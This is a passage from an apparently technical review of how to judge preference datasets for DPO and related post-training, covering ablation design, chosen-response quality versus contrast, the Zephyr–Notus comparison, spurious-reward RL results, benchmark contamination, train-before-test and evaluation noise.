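Training on each source alone would reveal the problem. Each source adds 4 points on its own and 1 point when the other is already included. The average is 2.5 points per source, and the two averages add up to the full 5 points. But testing every combination of seven sources takes 128 runs, and TuluDPO has more than seven, so developers would normally test only sources that seem likely to overlap.

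Sources can also depend on each other. If source A helps only when source B is present, removing either one loses the whole benefit, and adding up the losses counts it twice. Removing a source also makes the dataset smaller, so a fair test replaces the missing pairs with more from the remaining sources. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and recommend robustness checks and error analysis as other approaches.

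### Better chosen responses or a wider gap?

Researchers disagree about what makes preference pairs useful for DPO. Pan and colleagues say it is mainly the quality of the chosen response, while Geng and colleagues say the contrast between the two responses can be enough, even if both are weak. The main experiments in both papers start from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint (which both call a "base model"), so a difference in starting point can't explain the disagreement.

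Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers, from best to worst, and averaged their results over three runs. On UltraFeedback, raising the chosen response from "low" to "best" while keeping the worst response as the rejected one lifted the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Lowering the rejected response from "high" to "worst" while keeping the best response as the chosen one lifted the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. On Open Assistant 2, the same two changes added 5.7 and 1.3 points, respectively.

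This result may not be due to chosen quality alone, because raising the quality of the chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses. Let $q_c$ and $q_r$ be the quality of the chosen and rejected responses, and $g = q_c - q_r$ the gap. If the benefit of a pair were roughly $a\,q_c + b\,g$, raising $q_c$ by one point with $q_r$ fixed would add $a + b$, while lowering $q_r$ by one point with $q_c$ fixed would add only $b$. To measure $a$ alone, an experiment has to raise $q_c$ and $q_r$ by the same amount, so that $g$ stays fixed.

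Pan and colleagues ran that experiment too. With the gap nearly constant, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. With the chosen responses identical, a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4. Dividing by the changes in reward-model score, one point of chosen quality was worth about 2.3 to 4.0 points on the benchmark and one point of gap about 0.3 to 0.9. (Another comparison in the paper credits the gap with 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses differed in quality there, although the paper describes their quality as constant.)

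Geng and colleagues kept the prompts of the Tulu 3 preference dataset but replaced all the responses with those of small models. They always labeled the larger model's response as the chosen one.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
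| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | Mostly much larger models | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the original dataset's chosen responses higher than Qwen 3B's, with an average of 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98, yet the two datasets worked about equally well. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers helped a checkpoint that scored 11.4 points higher than that model.

A model with a low average score can still do well on a particular benchmark. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the Tulu checkpoint's 31.2, so the checkpoint's rise to 42.6 on that test does not show that it learned from weak data. Instruction following is better evidence, because the Tulu checkpoint rose from 71.3 to 78.6 after training, while the Qwen model scored only 64.0.

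The team then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to roughly the level of the starting checkpoint, and made little difference above it. Geng and colleagues reached this second conclusion by comparing the best result for each model that supplied chosen responses. The finding that quality made little difference above that level is more convincing because this comparison should have favoured the 72-billion model, which had six possible partners while the 1.5-billion one had only one.

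Two pairings lowered the score. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones came from another large model (14 or 32 billion). The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was learning to avoid good behaviour, since both responses were much better than its own. An excellent chosen response that is better than the rejected one therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement.

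### Pairs with small margins

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with larger margins gave better results. But those pairs may also have had better chosen responses, since a response needs a high score to win by a wide margin.

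Their next experiment changed the loss rather than the data. After DPO on the other pairs, they compared three ways of handling the 7,387 pairs with the smallest margins: continuing with DPO, dropping the pairs, or using SFT on the chosen responses. SFT gave the best length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, so the responses in these pairs were apparently useful even though the preferences were not. Showing that the small margins matter would also require SFT on an equal number of chosen responses from large-margin pairs.

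The full method, which also sorts pairs from easy to hard, scored 14.42 on Llama against 9.37 for ordinary DPO. It also beat DPO on Mistral 7B (7.67 against 5.14) and Qwen2.5 7B (3.45 against 2.38). On Llama, however, its win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, was lower than DPO's (16.6 against 20.4). The method was also sensitive to the margin cutoff. When the team used SFT for every pair with a margin below 1.5 instead of 0.5, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 3.80, almost exactly the starting checkpoint's score.

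Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied the same question in mathematical reasoning, using Nemotron-8B. They took all the rejected solutions from one 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily. They attribute the rise to the widening gap between chosen and rejected solutions. But the chosen solutions were also improving, so Pan and colleagues could read the same result as evidence that the quality of chosen solutions matters.

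Lee and colleagues also tested whether the correctness of the final answer matters. They made four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, with all the solutions from one model:

- correct chosen over incorrect
- correct chosen over correct
- incorrect chosen over incorrect
- incorrect chosen over correct

All four raised the mathematics average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. The normal order, correct over incorrect, did best. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal must lie in the quality of the reasoning, but a gain from reversed pairs is also reason to suspect that preferences are not the cause. Pairs of two correct solutions helped too, and their labels were random unless something other than correctness ranked them. The team kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which could by itself produce small gains in all four. Their learning rate was also a tenth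 of Zephyr's, so the models may not have changed enough to show a difference.

In another experiment, they ranked pairs by the gap between the two responses in each of five aspects of reasoning, such as factual accuracy and whether each step follows from the last. DPO on the top 5,000 pairs did about as well as on all 16,500, whichever aspect they used. They didn't compare these selections with random sets of 5,000, so the result may only mean that 5,000 pairs are enough. The aspects also overlap. Of the top 1,000 pairs for the coherence of individual steps, 87.1% were also in the top 1,000 for the coherence of the overall strategy, so a test comparing these two selections would use mostly the same data for both.

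### Do the results conflict?

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Pan and colleagues' data show a large benefit from contrast. Training on pairs that prefer "low" responses to the worst ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8, more than half of the gain from using the best responses as chosen. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of chosen responses matters when it is below the starting checkpoint's level. If many of Pan and colleagues' lower tiers fall below that level, the two sets of results are consistent.

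The measures also differ, since Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average it with 10 others. The quality of the chosen response had its largest effect on AlpacaEval 2. On UltraFeedback, raising that quality from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but only about 1 point each in school mathematics and instruction following.

The real disagreement is over whether the chosen responses set a ceiling. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to produce responses much better than those it learned to prefer. Their own formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss suggests otherwise:

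$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \left(\frac{p_c(y)}{p_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $p_c(y)$ and $p_r(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ among the chosen and rejected responses. The formula assumes the two responses are drawn independently. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, everything cancels except $p_c$, so the trained model reproduces the chosen responses and can't do better. But $\beta$ is often 0.1, which raises the ratio $p_c(y)/p_r(y)$ to the tenth power. A response that is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones becomes about 58 times as likely, relative to one that is equally common in both. DPO can therefore push a model well past the typical chosen response, as it did with the bold headings.

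An experiment could settle much of the remaining question by repeating Pan and colleagues' constant-gap comparison using only chosen responses that are better than those the starting checkpoint produces. If Geng and colleagues are right, improving the chosen responses further should make little difference.

### From Zephyr to Notus

In 2023 the data annotation company Argilla relabelled UltraFeedback and used it to train Notus, a rival to Zephyr. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the two models differ only in their preference dataset. If so, comparing them is a rare public test of labels alone.

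UltraFeedback has two kinds of GPT-4 scores. One is an overall score for each response, and the other is a set of separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Argilla noticed that some responses with the highest possible overall score came with very negative written comments. It therefore chose the response with the best average rating instead. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that this changed the chosen response for about 30,000 of 63,000 prompts. (Tunstall and colleagues' paper says that Zephyr's chosen responses had the highest mean score, which sounds like Argilla's method, but Argilla found that Zephyr's data used the overall score.)

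| | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| The same average without TruthfulQA | 51.27 | 52.65 |

The last row leaves out TruthfulQA because it overlaps with UltraFeedback. Notus is 0.82 points ahead of Zephyr on AlpacaEval, less than the standard error of 1.03 that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's score. Preference training added only about 5 points to the 85.65 scored by Zephyr's SFT checkpoint, so different preference data had little room to change the result. The earlier comparison of 14 datasets on one chat model is stronger evidence that separate ratings work better than a single overall label.

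Argilla changed the response pairs as well as the labels. It picked a new rejected response at random from the other three and left out ties, so many pairs have new text on both sides. The new labels may also reward different qualities. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that reducing UltraFeedback's ratings to one verdict forces a choice between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict. Averaging the ratings may settle that conflict differently from using the overall score.

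The training changed slightly too. Argilla wrote its own code for loading and preparing the data, and adapted the recipe to GPUs with less memory. It also found that Zephyr's public configuration left out the warm-up setting, which controls how gradually the learning rate rises, and that Zephyr's paper and code specified different optimizers.

Even the starting checkpoint was probably different. Argilla trained Notus from zephyr-7b-sft-full, which its model card describes as the SFT model behind Zephyr. But according to the card for Hugging Face's *mistral-7b-sft-beta*, Hugging Face trained Zephyr from that checkpoint, uploaded on 26 October 2023. The first commit for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-sft-full* (2023) dates from 9 November, about three weeks before Argilla released Notus. Both checkpoints are Mistral 7B after SFT on the same UltraChat data, but they appear to come from separate training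 runs. Hugging Face retrained zephyr-7b-sft-full in January 2024, so anyone repeating the comparison would need the November weights. The settings on the current card belong to the later run.

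## Could the gain come from what the base model already knew?

Part of a gain often comes from what the base model already knew. Training can teach a model to write answers in the form a test expects, to use a method it already knew, or to produce an answer it memorised in pretraining. In one clear demonstration, reinforcement learning with random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21 points, almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

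Subtracting the starting score doesn't remove this influence, because a model may score well below what it can do. Suppose a model can solve a fraction $a$ of a test's questions but initially gives an acceptable answer to only a fraction $u_0$ of those. Training raises the second fraction to $u_1$ and adds new ability $d$. Then

$$\text{gain} = (a+d)\,u_1 - a\,u_0 = a\,(u_1-u_0) + d\,u_1$$

The first term is ability the base model already had but the test missed, and the second is new ability. If a dataset teaches only the answer format, so that $d=0$ and $u_1=0.95$, no model trained on it learns to solve anything new. Yet a model with $a=0.7$ and $u_0=0.6$ rises from 42 to 66.5, a gain of 24.5 points, while a model with $a=0.4$ and $u_0=0.9$ gains only 2 points, from 36 to 38.

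### Two studies from 2023

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and learns which style and format to use during alignment. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

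Comparing LIMA with GPT-4 can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because the two models differ in almost every respect. A fairer comparison is with LLaMA 65B, the same base model LIMA used, fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in an older dataset called Alpaca. Judges tended to prefer LIMA. Because the base model was the same, this preference is due to the fine-tuning data, and LIMA's dataset was much smaller.

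The ablations also used a single base model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. On a helpfulness scale of 1 to 6, the model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about 0.5 points higher than the one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's "how to" articles, although the two sources may differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as much data brought no improvement. These results show that the choice of examples matters, but they are weak evidence about pretraining because the base model never changed.

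Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment that added 30 conversations to the 1,000 single-turn examples. The share of excellent replies in longer conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples could hardly have taught a model to converse from scratch, though the test covered only ten conversations.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, varied both the data and the base model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the fine-tuning did not improve scores on tests of knowledge and coding, even with more imitation data. Using a larger base model did improve them. The models had mainly copied ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list,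 the imitation model also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain most from building better base models. Their results on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, complicate this conclusion:

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Short factual questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
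| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Changing the dataset changed the score by 12 points on both models, while changing the model changed it by 3 to 5. But much of the dataset effect may come from answer format. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. The factual dataset had answers of a few words, and the broad one had conversational answers. A model could therefore know the same facts after either kind of training and get very different scores.

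Later results are harder to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning adds almost nothing. Fine-tuning on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a large set of worked solutions, raised Llama3.1-8B's average mathematics score by 58 points, and format alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. Both 2023 studies used far less data like this. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only supervised learning and simple ways of collecting responses.

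### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program normally rewards a model for each correct answer. They instead used poorer rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining. The scores below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after 300 training steps.

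| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain from reported start (49.4) | Gain from disputed start (64.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column reflects a dispute about the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most of them reported starting scores well below those from standard evaluations. Better prompts or better ways of extracting the answer would have produced some of the gains without training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives the two figures as 49.4 and 64.3.

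Using the higher start cuts the gain from random rewards by more than two-thirds. This correction is rough, since a better prompt might also raise the scores after training. The bottom row also depends on when training stopped, because that model had reached 71.4 at step 150. The difference between correct and random rewards is still 7.7 points in both columns, so a control on the same model measures what the correct answers added even when people disagree about the starting score.

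The results were very different on other models:

| Starting checkpoint | Correct rewards | Wrong-answer rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain, but slower |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Large gain | Clear gain | Less consistent |
| OLMo 2 7B | Clear gain | Little change | Little change |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Smaller gain | No gain | No gain |

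Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its answers although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 without any training. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6 to 22.2, because that model reasoned worse in code.

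Code explains only part of the gain. When the team withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, format rewards no longer produced a gain, but wrong-answer rewards still raised the MATH-500 score.

### Memorised answers

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

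| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the Qwen model completed the question with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power", which it could not have worked out from the prompt, and correctly answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each question. The two benchmarks from which the models completed no questions are newer than the models, which supports contamination as the explanation.

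Memorisation affects comparisons of preference datasets too. Djuhera and colleagues compared Llama with Qwen2.5-7B on benchmarks that included MATH, so memorised problems could explain part of Qwen's higher starting score.

To test the role of memory, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new, randomly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse. They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The test is suggestive, but it changed more than contamination, since long arithmetic expressions are unlike competition problems and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 are a closer comparison because that exam is a real competition held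 after the models' training data ended. Poor rewards changed scores on it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards for wrong answers, the probability it assigned to the correct MATH-500 answers rose, while the probability it assigned to the text as a whole fell. In Llama and OLMo, both fell. Copying internal activations from the trained model into the original one restored many correct answers, and the team located the critical step in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered performance on contaminated problems.

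This is good evidence that the training changed how Qwen retrieves answers. It is weaker evidence of how much of the gain came from memory, because Yan and colleagues treated every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, and some of those problems may have improved because of format or code. They also found small gains on the clean LiveMathBench, on the same questions regardless of the reward, and suggest that format was responsible.

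### How can random rewards train a model?

The experiments used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. With random rewards, these differences average zero, so training should not push the model in any consistent direction.

The 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper attributes the gains to clipping, which stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than about 20%. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never limits its increase. The probabilities of tokens the model already favours can therefore rise more freely than those of other tokens. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping did not reliably improve.

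Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result. In repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Over hundreds of steps, small updates in a consistent direction can matter more than large random ones that cancel out. They also found that clipping made the model's outputs more predictable, but this sometimes accompanied better accuracy and sometimes worse.

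Chen and colleagues also dispute the contamination explanation. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6 to 76.6 on MATH-500 when they trained it further with random rewards, while a small Qwen-Math model showed no similar gain. But they also say that both the Llama model's base and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so the experiment doesn't rule out memorization as the cause of the gain.

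They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards damage them less. If $n$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the useful signal from correct rewards has size $n(G-n)/G$, and random rewards destroy that amount on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve, since the average loss equals the entire useful signal and leaves nothing to learn from.

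How random rewards improve the model is unsettled, but all the explanations attribute the improvement to something the model could already do, because random rewards contain no information about mathematics.

### What this means for preference data

These results come from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and none of the experiments used preference pairs. DPO has no such clipping step, and shuffled labels initially give it no consistent direction, so random preferences may well not produce similar gains.

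Gains from preference datasets are also hard to interpret. If the chosen responses usually end with a clearly marked answer, DPO could raise the mathematics score of a model that often leaves the answer out. The same dataset would look useless on a model that already marks its answers. The first model's improvement would be real, but a better prompt might have achieved it without training. Testing the starting checkpoint with a few worked examples in the prompt would show how much of the gain a prompt can recover.

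The mathematics results also generalise only to a limited extent. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, supports the view that this sort of training mostly brings out existing abilities, but notes that academic experiments use little compute and expects much larger training runs to teach new behaviour.

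### Different training, same improvements

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs, most of them public models from different research groups. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan calls both "base models", but the first had already been through SFT on another model's reasoning. The study focused on problems that the starting checkpoint solved occasionally, but less than 10% of the time.

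Runs from the same checkpoint tended to improve on the same problems, even though the groups had used different data and algorithms. Duan measured this with a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any prediction could be expected to reach with the average gain on each problem. The ceiling is $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the reliability of that average, estimated by comparing one half of the runs with the other. It was 0.89 for one checkpoint and 0.90 for the other, but the correlation between the two checkpoints' average gains was only 0.25.

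A list of problems that a model solves only after training on a new dataset is poor evidence of the dataset's quality, because other training might have fixed many of the same problems. An existing model trained from the same starting checkpoint can serve as a control. Its gains had an average correlation of 0.52 with those of a new run, compared with 0.34 for the best predictor Duan could measure beforehand.

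The data could still matter a lot. The shared pattern accounted for only 28% and 36% of the variation in a single run's gains, and sampling noise for 5% and 7%. The rest was specific to each run and includes the effects of its data, algorithm and seed, which Duan's design can't separate.

Final accuracy was much easier to predict than gain. Measurements taken before training captured 54–58% of the explainable variation in accuracy but only 24–30% of the explainable variation in gain. A method that correctly predicts which model will score highest may therefore be much worse at predicting where training will help.

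### Leaked tests in base models

Contamination extends beyond Qwen2.5. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported tests of four recent base models on 20 benchmarks. After answering a question, the models kept generating text, and some wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. One reproduced the original's misspelling of "example". The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

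| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE went from first to last, but its adjusted score is probably too low, because it might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. However, the strict rule misses partial memorization. For example, ERNIE's leakage was 96.3% on HumanEval but 6.1% on HumanEval+, which reuses the same coding problems with its own reference solutions. So finding no leakage on MATH-500 in any of the four models doesn't prove that they never saw it.

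Leakage can distort a dataset's gain in either direction. ERNIE scored 100 on HumanEval before any post-training, so even an excellent coding dataset could not raise its score. Another model might recall the answers only when it responds in the right format, so a dataset that taught the format would appear to have taught solutions the model had already memorised. Comparing two datasets on one model doesn't solve this, because one may trigger more recall than the other.

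### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed a correction called train-before-test. It gives every model, including the starting checkpoint, the same training on the test's type of task before comparing them. If a fine-tuned model's lead came only from familiarity with the format, it should disappear once the other models have had this training.

The original version uses SFT as practice, so the results depend on the practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Some benchmarks also have no suitable practice data.

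Wang and Heckel replaced SFT with two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round used one example with a known answer. The second used the test questions without their answers and rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Choosing a different example for the first round changed the result by less than one point.

They applied this practice to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other groups had fine-tuned from it. In the published scores, the fine-tuned models led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after practice. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its advantage, which suggests that learning from a much stronger model's reasoning can add something that practice does not. This is another challenge to the strongest reading of the 2023 imitation study.

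The practice in Wang and Heckel's method resembles the post-training under evaluation, since rewarding a model for its most common answer raised Qwen's score by 27 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The method also doesn't remove contamination. If poor rewards can trigger memorised answers, practice on the test questions might do so too. Wang and Heckel checked their method by having models practise on half of the questions and testing them on the other half, but a model could have memorised both halves.

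Train-before-test is also hard to apply to alignment. There is no majority answer to a request for advice, and a model that practised refusing harmful requests would acquire the behaviour that a safety dataset is meant to teach. The method suits tests where format is a nuisance, but not tests where the developer wants to change the response style.

### Does a safety score measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues addressed the related problem that a model may score higher on a safety benchmark merely because it is more capable. They tested many models on a set of general benchmarks and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models (the first principal component). They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and scores on each safety benchmark.

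Scores on some safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with capability. On such a benchmark, a stronger base model will usually score higher whatever preference data it is trained on. Scores on other benchmarks correlated weakly or negatively with capability. For instance, more capable models tend to know more about dangerous subjects, so they do worse on benchmarks that penalise such knowledge.

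The correlation describes differences between models, but a claim about a dataset concerns its effect on a single model. A dataset can raise a model's score on a benchmark that usually follows capability without making the model more capable. In Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment, for example, the TruthfulQA score rose while the overall average barely changed. It would be a mistake to dismiss that rise just because TruthfulQA usually follows capability.

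A low correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since a very noisy test would correlate weakly with anything. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include and whether those models' capability scores are sound. Leaked test questions could make a model look more capable than it is, as they did for ERNIE. For a claim about a dataset, it is more informative to report the changes in both safety and general capability from the same starting checkpoint, using the same prompts.

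## Could chance or unequal tuning explain the difference?

Chance or unequal tuning could explain many of the small differences between preference datasets, but probably not the largest ones. In Djuhera and colleagues' comparison, Qwen scored 0.13 points higher when trained on ORPO than on UltraFeedback, and Llama scored 3.52 points higher when trained on TuluDPO than on HelpSteer. Each score came from one training run. If scores vary by about 0.3 points from run to run, a developer would need about 84 runs per dataset to detect the smaller gap reliably, but only one run per dataset to detect the larger one.

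### Four sources of error

The same comparison can give a different result the next time for four reasons:

- A benchmark contains a limited set of questions, and another equally good set might favour the other dataset.
- Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.
- A new training seed produces a different model.
- A judge, whether a person or a model, makes mistakes and has preferences.

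Suppose a developer trains $n$ models on each of two datasets, and every model answers each of $N$ questions $K$ times. Leaving the judge aside, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nKN} + \frac{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{question}}$ measures how much the true gap varies between questions, $\sigma^2_{\text{response}}$ measures how much repeated answers to one question vary, and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ measures how much a model's expected score varies between training runs. More training runs reduce the response and seed terms, but only more questions reduce the question term.

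Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, as an example. If two models each solve about half of the problems, a gap must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant when the analysis treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, because similar models tend to fail on the same problems. Also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

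Head-to-head comparisons are just as noisy. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a variant of DPO won 52% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on 224 prompts, with a 95% interval of 46% to 59%.

### Published gains that shrank

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (April 2025) showed in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* how much scores on small mathematics tests depend on luck. They evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for generating answers. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC.

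They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15 looks too high, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions can't exceed 9.1 points, and the largest in their later results table is 9.0. It may be the range between seeds instead. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is larger than most gains from a preference dataset.

The team then re-evaluated published models under standard conditions, averaging ten seeds on the small tests. These models all came from reinforcement learning on the same checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

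| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS (three versions) | 28.9–31.3 | 21.3–24.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement for Open-RS, STILL-3 or the larger Light-R1. II-Thought and FastCuRL made modest gains on AIME 2024 that mostly did not carry over to the newer exam. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning held up better. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3 for the Qwen model it started from.

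STILL-3's six-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error from response sampling, so luck in generating answers is unlikely to explain it. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the gains fall within the spread of the starting checkpoint's individual evaluations, but that test is too strict because an average of ten evaluations is much less noisy than one. However, AIME 2024's 30 questions are too few to show that the gain extends to other questions, and the lead on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points.

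Hardware and evaluation software also affect scores. One model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and S1.1-7B scored 22.2 with one evaluation program and 17.7 with another.

### Training the same model again

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated finished models, so their results don't show how much a score would change if someone repeated the training. Several studies from 2026 repeated DPO with new seeds, and the variation ranged from negligible to very large.

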